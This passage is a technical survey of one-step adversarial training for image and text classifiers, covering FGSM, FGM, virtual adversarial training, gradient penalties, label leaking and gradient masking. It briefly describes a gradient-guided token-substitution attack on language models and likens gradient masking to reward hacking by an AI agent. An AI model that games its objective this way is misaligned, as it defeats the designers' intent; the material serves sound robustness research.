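This takes two forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that one-step training roughly doubles training time. Dropping the clean half of the loss would barely reduce the computation, because the attack needs the first two passes anyway. Each further attack step adds two passes, so training against three-step PGD takes eight passes.

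Ordinary data augmentation also trains the model on altered images, such as digits shifted by a few pixels. Those alterations are likely to occur in the test data and do not depend on the model. FGSM examples rarely occur naturally, but they target the current model's weaknesses. Both methods keep the original label, which is safe for FGSM only if ε is too small to change what a person would see.

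### Random noise of the same size

Adding random noise would be simpler, since it needs no gradient. Suppose that each coordinate moves up or down by ε with equal probability. Averaged over the noise, the second-order expansion of the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \sum_i H_{ii},$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to coordinate i. The first-order term has disappeared, because the noise goes against the gradient as often as along it. FGSM's predicted gain, $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, is proportional to ε instead of ε², so for small budgets it is much larger.

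For example, suppose a two-class linear classifier for MNIST digits has 784 weights, each 0.02 in magnitude, and an image lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. With ε = 0.25, random noise raises the average loss by about 0.002, while FGSM raises it by about 3.2. Training on the noisy images would therefore barely penalise the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training maxout networks with two kinds of noise and attacking them with FGSM at ε = 0.25:

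| Training | Error rate on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Noise drawn evenly from −ε to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Neither kind of noise made much difference. FGSM training removed about four fifths of the errors, but the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

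### The other MNIST results of 2014

Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. A maxout network that already used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, had a test error of 0.94 per cent without FGSM training and 0.84 per cent with it. The difference is ten mistakes on 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues got a clearer result with a larger network, increasing each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, this network overfitted somewhat and had an error of 1.14 per cent. With adversarial training, the error on clean validation images levelled off while the error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images. Four of five runs ended with an error of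 0.77 per cent and the fifth with 0.83 per cent, averaging 0.782 per cent. This average was the best published result for models that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79 per cent.

The robustness figures come only from FGSM, and they suggest that FGSM was missing some errors. FGSM examples computed on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself, even though an attacker with access to the model's own gradient should do better. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of 40.9 per cent on the original.

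Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbing the hidden layers. In networks whose hidden units have no upper limit, training made the activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. Perturbing the input avoids this problem because the network cannot rescale its input images.

### The exact penalty in logistic regression

Logistic regression shows what adversarial training does to the weights. FGSM, which is exact for this model, lowers the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With the softplus function, $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, the loss under attack is

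$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big).$$

For an L2 budget, the worst perturbation is $-\varepsilon y\, w / \|w\|_2$. It lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$, so $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$ in the formula. Training on attacked examples is therefore the same as training on the original ones with a norm of the weights inside the loss.

The 2014 paper prints the L-infinity loss as $\zeta(y(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w \cdot x - b))$, which wrongly multiplies the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ by the label y. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trace the mistake to the sign of the input gradient, which the 2014 paper gives as $-\operatorname{sign}(w)$ instead of $-y\operatorname{sign}(w)$. The printed formula is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it describes a perturbation that moves the example away from the boundary and makes it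 easier to classify. With a margin of 2 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 3$, the correct loss is 1.31 for either class, but the printed formula gives 0.007 for the class labelled −1, which is lower than the loss of 0.13 without any attack.

The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep the weights small. Weight decay pulls on the weights with the same strength λ whatever the model predicts. When the norm is inside the softplus, its pull is

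$$\varepsilon\, \sigma\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where the σ factor is the probability that the model gives the wrong class after the attack. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is 3, this factor is 0.73 for an example with a margin of 2 and 0.0009 for one with a margin of 10. The penalty therefore fades once the model classifies an example confidently enough to withstand the attack. If the attack still leaves an example badly misclassified, the factor is close to 1 and the penalty acts like L1 weight decay with λ = ε.

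Galloway and colleagues object that the penalty fades only for confident correct predictions, which require a small ε. Whether the penalty fades depends on the example's L-infinity distance to the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_1$. If a correctly classified example is farther away than ε, scaling up the weights lowers its loss under attack, and the penalty can shrink towards zero. Scaling up the weights raises that loss when the example is closer than ε, so the penalty stays strong. Goodfellow and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

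### Whether weight decay can replace adversarial training

To compare the two methods, Galloway and colleagues returned to a task from the 2014 paper in which logistic regression separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.25, with the undefended model's figures taken from the 2014 paper:

| Training | Error on unaltered digits | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6% | 99% |
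| L2 weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 weight decay | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay helped much more than the 2014 paper had suggested. FGSM training did better against FGSM than the two weight-decay models in the table, but a far stronger L1 penalty lowered the error further, to 25 per cent. Galloway and colleagues prefer moderate L2 weight decay to either, because it protects against more kinds of attack. Turning a few well-chosen pixels white reduced the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance, while the undefended model and the one with L2 weight decay remained much more accurate. At ε = 0.5, FGSM training failed altogether. These results are good reasons not to treat robustness under one norm as general robustness.

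Early evidence that weight decay protects deep networks was limited. Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network and found that even λ = 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used for adversarial training, left the training error above 5 per cent. Smaller values gave no benefit. They argued that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do to a network with several outputs, because it assumes the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each output, when a single perturbation rarely suits all of them. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) tested a stronger L2 penalty on LeNet, a small convolutional network. Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent and made the network somewhat less vulnerable.

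Tanner and colleagues provide a more general comparison for linear classifiers. They assume Gaussian inputs and noisy labels from a hidden linear rule, and let the numbers of training examples and input coordinates grow at a fixed ratio. In this limit they can calculate the error rates exactly. Their attacks and defences use a weighted L2 budget, which is the same as FGM's budget when the weights are equal.

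They split the error under attack into two parts. The first is the ordinary error on unaltered inputs. The second, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to change the label. Training with FGM affects these two parts differently depending on the data:

- **All features have the same variance and the same exposure to attack.** With plenty of data, adversarial training makes no difference to either part. Its effect shrinks at least in proportion to the number of training examples per coordinate. A likely reason is that the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ then favours no direction over another, and merely shortening w changes none of a linear classifier's labels.
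- **Some features are easier to attack than others.** Adversarial training can now help even with unlimited data, because it shifts weight away from the fragile features. Protecting those features more strongly lowers the boundary error but raises the ordinary error. The total falls if the attacker's budget is small enough, and otherwise it may rise.
- **The attack mostly affects directions unrelated to the label.** Strong enough training removes the boundary error at no cost in accuracy. If the attack affects the directions that determine the label, there is a single best training budget, and the trainer has to find it by trying several.

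Protecting every direction equally, as ordinary FGM training does, worked well in this model. It mainly affects the fragile features, because the robust ones have larger margins. Tanner and colleagues found that equal protection was also effective for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

They also tested whether L2 weight decay could have the same effect as adversarial training. Even after they chose its strength to minimise the ordinary error, that error depended on the budget used in adversarial training, so tuning weight decay did not make the two methods equivalent. For small budgets, they could approximate adversarial training by adding two penalties to the ordinary loss, one proportional to the length of w and one to the square of that length. The strengths of both penalties depend on the data, so a fixed weight decay coefficient cannot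 reproduce them.

### The penalty on the input gradient

A deep network has no single weight vector whose norm could appear in the loss, but the input gradient g plays a similar role. Lyu and colleagues added the predicted gains of FGSM and FGM to the training loss, which gives

$$\text{FGSM training:}\;\; L + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \text{FGM training:}\;\; L + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_2 .$$

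Training on attacked examples thus approximately adds a penalty on the steepness of the loss around each training input. These formulas assume that every example is adversarial. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that the penalty has weight ε/2 for the half-and-half objective of 2014, so mixing in clean examples has the same effect, to first order, as halving the attack budget ε.

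For logistic regression, the L1 norm of the input gradient is $\|w\|_1$ times the probability of the wrong class, so this penalty also shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct class. In a network with several layers, the penalty depends on how the weights combine around each input instead of on the size of each weight, which is another difference from weight decay.

Goodfellow and colleagues raised the difficulty that the sign function is flat except where it jumps, so training by gradient descent treats the perturbation as a constant and ignores how the attack would change if the weights changed. The equivalence implies that this makes no difference to first order. Differentiating $g \cdot \delta$ with respect to the weights while holding δ at $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$ gives exactly the derivative of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, wherever no entry of g is zero. The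 same is true of FGM and the L2 norm. This is consistent with the 2014 experiments, in which perturbations that responded smoothly to the weights, such as small rotations of the image, were less effective.

A trainer can also apply the penalty directly, without making adversarial examples. The L2 version is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. It computes the input gradient by backpropagation, then backpropagates through that calculation to find how the weights affect the gradient's norm. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), earlier researchers struggled with this second derivative and used approximations, such as penalising one layer at a time. The 2016 paper gives an exact procedure and interprets several adversarial training methods as approximations to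 it.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second backpropagation by estimating the gradient's size from how much the loss changes between nearby inputs (finite differences). If the step between those inputs follows the gradient, this is very similar to one-step adversarial training with a tiny step and a correspondingly larger weight. The estimate made the penalty practical for ImageNet, where training took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

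Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the penalty with adversarial training in experiments, which Lyu and colleagues had not done. They trained identical six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with a gradient penalty and others on half clean and half adversarial images. At matching strengths, the two methods produced almost the same accuracy, average gradient norm and vulnerability to PGD. Training with seven-step PGD gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

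The choice between the L1 and L2 penalties made little difference either, once Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had adjusted the budgets for the number of coordinates. Across their networks, the two norms of the gradient rose and fell in proportion, so penalising one also reduced the other. However, these tests used a budget of only 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, and a first-order approximation is more accurate at small budgets.

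### Where the equivalence breaks down

With a larger budget, the curvature of the loss makes the first-order estimate less accurate. In the logistic regression example with a margin of 2, the attack raises the loss by more than three times the first-order estimate, so a gradient penalty of weight ε would be much weaker than training on the attacked example. In a deep network, the estimate can be too low or too high, since the loss may curve upwards or downwards along the step.

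Lyu and colleagues tried to account for curvature in the L2 case by approximating the matrix of second derivatives with the product of the gradient with itself. This gave them an extra term, $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|g\|_2^2$, but left out the curvature of the predicted probabilities. In logistic regression, when the model gives the true class a probability of 99 per cent, the correct second-order term is 99 times as large as theirs.

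A gradient penalty reduces the slope of the loss at the original image, while FGSM training reduces the loss at the end of the step. A network can therefore have a low loss at the end of the step and still have a steep slope at the original image, if the loss rises at first and then falls again. Such a network would resist FGSM but remain vulnerable to PGD. A gradient penalty would discourage the steep slope, but it does not limit how quickly the loss rises farther from the image.

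The choice of activation function matters too. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, took a trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and made versions with GeLU or SiLU units, which resemble ReLU but have no sharp corner. They then trained each version on ImageNet, either with an L1 gradient penalty or against three-step PGD. The table gives the accuracy of the ReLU and GeLU versions, with the SiLU results close to those for GeLU:

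| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Three-step PGD | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Three-step PGD | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |

In a ReLU network the input gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so following the slope of the penalty may not reduce it. PGD training needs only the loss at the perturbed image, and changing the activation hardly affected it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained ReLU networks successfully with the penalty, but for much smaller perturbations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may also explain some earlier failures, since the penalty changes so drastically at the start that training can collapse without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

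With these changes, the penalty came much closer to multi-step adversarial training than researchers had expected. On Swin, a vision transformer with smooth activations, it reached 51.58 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12 per cent for training against three-step PGD. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same, at 77.78 per cent with the penalty and 77.20 per cent with PGD training. The penalty needed five passes per batch instead of eight and took about 63 per cent as long. Its weight relative to the clean loss was 1.5ε, whereas the first-order formula gives ε for a budget of ε.

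The gap between the two Swin models was 0.42 percentage points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. One would expect this if the gradient at the original image describes the loss well nearby and less well farther out. But the PGD-trained model was trained on attacks at 4/255, so training it at a smaller budget might have given it a larger lead at that budget.

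## L2-normalised perturbations in text models and for clean accuracy

Some researchers train on one-step perturbations only to reduce overfitting, and judge the result by accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a small gain in this accuracy on MNIST. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used the L2 step to look for a similar gain in text models.

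### Perturbing word embeddings

Words are discrete, so an attacker can add 0.01 to a pixel but not to the word "good". But a text network's first layer replaces each word with a vector of real numbers, called its embedding, and the later layers use only these vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and applied the FGM step to it, which gives a perturbation r of length ε. They then trained on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at s + r. The length ε applies to the whole text rather than to each word, so the embeddings with the largest gradients change most.

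The model learns its embeddings during training, which gives it an easy way to escape the perturbation. It could make every embedding 100 times larger and divide the next layer's weights by 100. Its predictions would stay the same, but a step of fixed length would have only a hundredth of the effect. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevent this by normalising each word's embedding $v_k$:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},$$

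where the mean and variance weight each word by its frequency in the training texts. Enlarging all the embeddings now changes nothing.

Their main test used IMDB, a set of movie reviews that the model must label as positive or negative. The reviews average 239 words, and each embedding has 256 coordinates, so s typically has about 61,000 coordinates. A budget of ε = 5 worked well. It moves a typical coordinate by about 0.02, or 2 per cent of its standard deviation.

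The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, and had first been trained to predict the next word in similar texts. The table gives its error rates on 25,000 test reviews. Some methods also perturbed 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

| Perturbation in training | Unlabelled reviews perturbed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 7.39% |
| Random | No | 7.20% |
| FGM | No | 6.21% |
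| Random | Yes | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | Yes | 5.91% |
| FGM and virtual adversarial | Yes | 6.09% |

FGM training prevented about 295 mistakes, compared with about 48 for random perturbations of the labelled reviews, so most of the gain came from the direction of the step. Normalisation did not contribute, since the baseline's error was slightly lower without it, at 7.33 per cent.

FGM training also changed the word embeddings. "Bad" went from being the third-closest word to "good" to being the 19th-closest. The two words were probably close at first because they appear in similar sentences and the model had first learned to predict words. Separating them makes sense for a sentiment classifier, because a small movement from "good" towards "bad" should not reverse the meaning of a review.

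### Virtual adversarial training

FGM needs the true label to compute the loss. Virtual adversarial training uses the model's current prediction instead, so it also works on unlabelled data. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, in whichever direction. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

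$$D(r) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x + r)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

The FGM formula fails here because D has its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The first useful term in the expansion is the second-order one, $D(r) \approx \frac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation lies along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

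Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H and rescaling the result to length 1. Each multiplication strengthens the component with the largest eigenvalue relative to the others. Computing H itself would take far too long for a large input, but the gradient of D a tiny distance ξ along a vector d is approximately ξHd. One iteration therefore needs only one backward pass to the input:

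1. Run the model on x and store its predicted probabilities.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Run the model on x + ξd, with ξ = 0.000001, and compute D.
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient g of D with respect to the perturbation.
5. Set $r = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$.

The trainer then runs the model on x + r, computes D between the stored probabilities and the new ones, and adds it to the training loss. Each update takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary training update.

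For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, the model gives each of two classes a probability of one half, and a perturbation changes the log-odds by $3r_1 + 4r_2$. Then

$$H = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If d starts as (1, 0), multiplication gives (2.25, 3) and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the direction in which the log-odds change fastest. Starting from (−1, 0) gives the opposite direction, which changes the probabilities just as much to second order.

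One iteration is enough in this example because H has only one non-zero eigenvalue, as it does in any two-class model, however many coordinates the input has. On IMDB, the virtual adversarial perturbation therefore points either in FGM's direction or in the opposite one, depending on the random start. The two methods' losses still differ because virtual adversarial training also penalises a perturbation that makes the model more confident.

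With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so one iteration removes nearly all of the random vector's irrelevant components. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, one, two and four iterations gave test errors of 14.18, 14.19 and 14.25 per cent. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second, and warn that other models and datasets may need more iterations.

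They also compared the method with random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, the test error was 6.67 per cent without perturbations, 6.30 per cent with random ones and 5.81 per cent with virtual adversarial ones. On MNIST, they tested both one-step rules as well:

| Perturbation in training | MNIST test error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11% |
| Random | 0.84% |
| L-infinity sign step | 0.79% |
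| L2 step | 0.71% |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.64% |

Random perturbations achieved more than half of the best gain on MNIST, a much larger share than on labelled IMDB reviews. They may have fallen short of the best gain because they make the training gradient noisier. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues tested this by averaging over nine random perturbations per update and choosing the best weight for the penalty. Random perturbations still did worse, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters.

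Virtual adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review excerpts, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow found that it raised the error from 17.9 to 19.1 per cent when used alone. FGM training lowered the error to 16.8 per cent, and the two together lowered it to 16.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the loss on unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on the few short labelled ones. The unlabelled texts were Amazon reviews, so a mismatch between the two sources may also have contributed.

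### Why accuracy gains are not evidence of security

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow do not present their method as a defence. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, so an attacker who submits text has to replace actual words or characters, which can move the embeddings much further than the training perturbation does. Each embedding has 256 normalised coordinates, and the embeddings of two unrelated words are typically about 23 apart. Replacing one word can therefore cause a change more than four times the limit of 5 that training allowed for the entire review, although close synonyms are nearer to each other.

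The input gradient can still help an attacker choose a replacement. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes an attack on language models based on the earlier HotFlip method. At each selected position, the attack uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token, a word or part of a word, would raise the loss. It then runs the model on the 50 tokens with the highest estimates to measure the actual loss, because a linear estimate can be badly wrong for a change as large as replacing a token. The experiment also puts random tokens in the same positions, which separates the effect of choosing harmful tokens from that of merely changing the text. A classifier's low error on unaltered IMDB reviews does not indicate how it would do in such a test.

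The same caution applies to images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with few labels, the perturbation size that gave the best accuracy made the images almost unrecognisable. Training for clean accuracy can use whatever size works best, but a security test has to use changes that an attacker could make.

### AdvProp and clean accuracy on ImageNet

On large image datasets, adversarial training had usually lowered clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) attributed part of this loss to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different feature statistics, so statistics computed over a mixture of the two don't describe either accurately.

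The AdvProp method uses one set of normalisation layers for clean images and another for adversarial ones, and shares all other weights between them. The attack and the adversarial half of the loss use the second set. After training, the second set is discarded and the network classifies every image with the first.

ResNet-50 had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.7 per cent with ordinary training. Mixing in adversarial images with shared normalisation lowered it by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images, raised it by 0.4. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which aims to reduce AdvProp's computation, reports a gain of 0.8 points from a reimplementation of AdvProp on ResNet-50. On the much larger EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp raised accuracy from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent. Shared normalisation reached 85.1 per cent, so separate statistics mattered little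 for clean accuracy on that network. They helped more on images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

AdvProp's default attack is multi-step PGD under an L-infinity budget, so these gains are not evidence for the L2 step. Xie and colleagues also tried a one-step attack with a budget of one brightness level. It worked best for the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, reaching 77.6 per cent accuracy compared with 77.1 per cent for five-step PGD at four levels. On EfficientNet-B7 it reached 85.0 per cent, most of the gain from the default attack. The budget changed along with the number of steps, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The one-step version takes about three forward and backward passes per update instead of seven, so it is attractive if clean accuracy is the only goal.

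### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both one-step rules on embeddings. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses the L2 step with ε = 0.01. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), on Bengali hate speech, uses the sign step in every other pass through the training data. The paper cites speed as the reason, reporting that preliminary trials took half as long as with PGD.

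*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) provides a more detailed test. It combines the sign step with methods that adapt a language model by training a small number of parameters, such as LoRA, which learns a compact correction to the model's weight matrices. The table gives clean accuracy for BERT, a widely used text model, on IMDB and on Banking77, a set of customer questions sorted by purpose.

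| Share of training data | Banking77, LoRA | Banking77, LoRA and sign step | IMDB, LoRA | IMDB, LoRA and sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.29% | 43.30% | 84.63% | 85.22% |
| 10% | 66.42% | 72.86% | 85.46% | 86.00% |
| 20% | 82.47% | 84.81% | 86.21% | 86.56% |
| 100% | 91.56% | 91.77% | 88.30% | 88.89% |

Across three adaptation methods, four datasets and five amounts of data, the sign step improved average accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons. Many gains were small, and most of the large ones came when data was scarce. When Cohen and colleagues trained all the weights of another model, DeBERTa-v3, on a small part of Banking77, the average gain was 0.9 points, compared with 19.6 for LoRA. They suggest that full training overfits the adversarial examples. Another possibility is that LoRA had not finished learning the task, since its gains were largest where its accuracy was lowest.

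With 1,000 Banking77 examples, the best L-infinity setting gave 72.86 per cent accuracy and the best L2 setting gave 70.24 per cent. But the L-infinity version worked well only near ε = 0.0001, and its accuracy fell to 4.41 per cent at 0.01. The L2 version was less sensitive to the budget, staying between about 67 and 70 per cent for budgets from 0.00001 to 1. The 72.86 per cent figure also appears in the main results above, so choosing the best of 21 settings on this dataset may have inflated the gain reported there.

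NEFTune adds random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning and needs no extra gradient computation. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites an earlier result in which NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 29.79 to 64.69 per cent. Random noise can therefore be a strong alternative to adversarial perturbations, even though it has a weak effect on the loss.

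On Banking77 questions with altered words, Cohen and colleagues found that the sign step beat both NEFTune and ordinary training by 3 to 8 points. On BLESS, which asks how two words are related, it made no clear difference. Clean accuracy was 89.83 per cent with the sign step, 89.81 per cent with ordinary training and 89.08 per cent with NEFTune. After one character was deleted, the figures were 60.84, 60.67 and 61.19 per cent, and these differences were well within the variation between runs.

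Deleting a letter can split a familiar token into several rare ones, which moves the embeddings far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained part of each batch on real character edits, using the gradient to choose the most harmful one. This raised accuracy after a deletion to 65.14 per cent.

The evidence on training with extra gradient steps is mixed and indirect. Cohen and colleagues found the one-step embedding perturbation less effective for generating text, so they switched to training on inputs rewritten by another language model. They compared this with FreeLB, which takes several gradient steps on the embeddings. On TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, FreeLB scored 76.57, compared with 68.09 for ordinary training and 69.34 for NEFTune. On SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, FreeLB scored 57.00, compared with 58.92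 for ordinary training and 59.72 for NEFTune. Training on the rewrites scored highest on both, but the comparison did not include the one-step method.

One-step embedding training can also collapse. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), BERT was trained with FGM on Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and its score fell from 42.7 to 10.9 per cent between the third and fourth passes through the data. RoBERTa, a related model, collapsed after the first pass. The paper attributes these collapses to a few attention heads (components that combine information from different words) whose gradients dominated the perturbation.

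## How one-step training fails

A model can learn to resist a one-step attack without becoming robust. In label leaking, the model recovers the true label from the perturbation. In gradient masking, the model's gradient stops pointing toward perturbations that fool it, although such perturbations still exist. In catastrophic overfitting, a model that has become robust to multi-step attacks suddenly loses that robustness partway through training. Most of the evidence on all three comes from training with L-infinity budgets.

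### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained copies of Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch of 32 images with one-step adversarial versions. They drew a separate ε for each image, up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. For one copy they used FGSM, which needs the true label. For another they used the one-step attack towards the least likely class, which does not. The table gives each copy's accuracy under its own training attack:

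| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, the FGSM-trained network was 12.1 percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on unperturbed ones, so the perturbation corrected the network's answer for at least 12 per cent of the images.

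In two-class logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is $-\varepsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)$, so it adds the same pattern to every image of one class and the negative of that pattern to every image of the other. The perturbed image therefore contains information about its label. A linear classifier cannot exploit this, because the pattern always moves its score away from the correct class. A deep network can develop extra units that detect the pattern and outweigh this effect, which lets it correctly label images it would otherwise get wrong. The pattern also varies with the image in a deep network, but Kurakin and colleagues argue that a single gradient step is still simple and predictable enough for the network to recognise. They found less label leaking with other one-step attacks that use the true label and none with iterative attacks, presumably because iterative attacks produce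 more varied perturbations.

The attack cannot leak the true label if it replaces that label with one that depends only on the image and the model's weights, because the altered image then contains no information about the true label that the original lacked. If the attack uses the model's predicted label and the prediction is wrong, the perturbation encodes the wrong label, and a network that decodes it only repeats its mistake. Using the least likely class is equally safe, because it also depends only on the image and the model.

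Kurakin and colleagues count an image's label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. By this measure, the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels. The attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented, so accuracy still fell, and nobody noticed the leak at the time.

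Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing perturbations from the predicted label for testing, but training on them worked poorly. After 90,000 steps, a network trained this way had 40.0 per cent accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7 per cent for an undefended network, 72.2 per cent for one trained with the least likely class and 83.2 per cent for one trained with FGSM itself. The predicted-label and FGSM perturbations differ only on images the network misclassifies, which are also the images where decoding the true label helps. Much of the apparent benefit of FGSM training on ImageNet may therefore have come from this leak of the true label.

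*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use the true label. The true label cannot have leaked in that case, although the paper still calls the effect label leaking. The paper attributes it to the gradient. In networks trained on one-step examples, the gradients at clean and adversarial images were slightly negatively correlated for ε between about 1 and 3, which suggests that a step in the FGSM direction can lower the loss and make the image easier to classify.

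### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues avoided label leaking by training a network on adversarial examples made without the true labels, but the network was hardly more robust to iterative attacks than an ordinary one. At ε = 16 it kept 73.9 per cent accuracy under the one-step attack towards the least likely class, but only 1.5 per cent under the iterative version, against 0.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method it kept 23.2 per cent, slightly less than the ordinary network's 25.9 per cent.

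*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains this by looking at what the training minimises:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ L(\theta, \, x + \delta_1(\theta, x, y), \, y) \big],$$

where $\delta_1$ is the perturbation from the one-step attack. The perturbation depends on the weights, and so a flexible network can reach a low value in two very different ways. It can make the loss low throughout the budget, which is real robustness. It can also make the linear approximation so poor that the attack returns a harmless point, while the loss remains high elsewhere in the budget. The paper compares the second outcome to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend.

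Measurements on 1,000 test images showed that Kurakin and colleagues' network had taken the second route. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19 per cent of the loss that an iterative attack reached, and on theirs it reached 7 per cent. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. To first order, one-step training penalises the size of the gradient, so the gradient should have shrunk, but its average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The loss was steep at the original image but curved so sharply that its slope there was a poor guide to its value farther away.

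Training also weakened the perturbations computed on the network. Perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2 per cent, while those from the trained network gave 31.1 per cent. The trained network misclassified 36.3 per cent of images under perturbations from Inception v4, and 26.6 per cent under perturbations from its own gradient. The MNIST network of 2014 was also slightly more vulnerable to another model's perturbations than to its own, which is a sign of masking.

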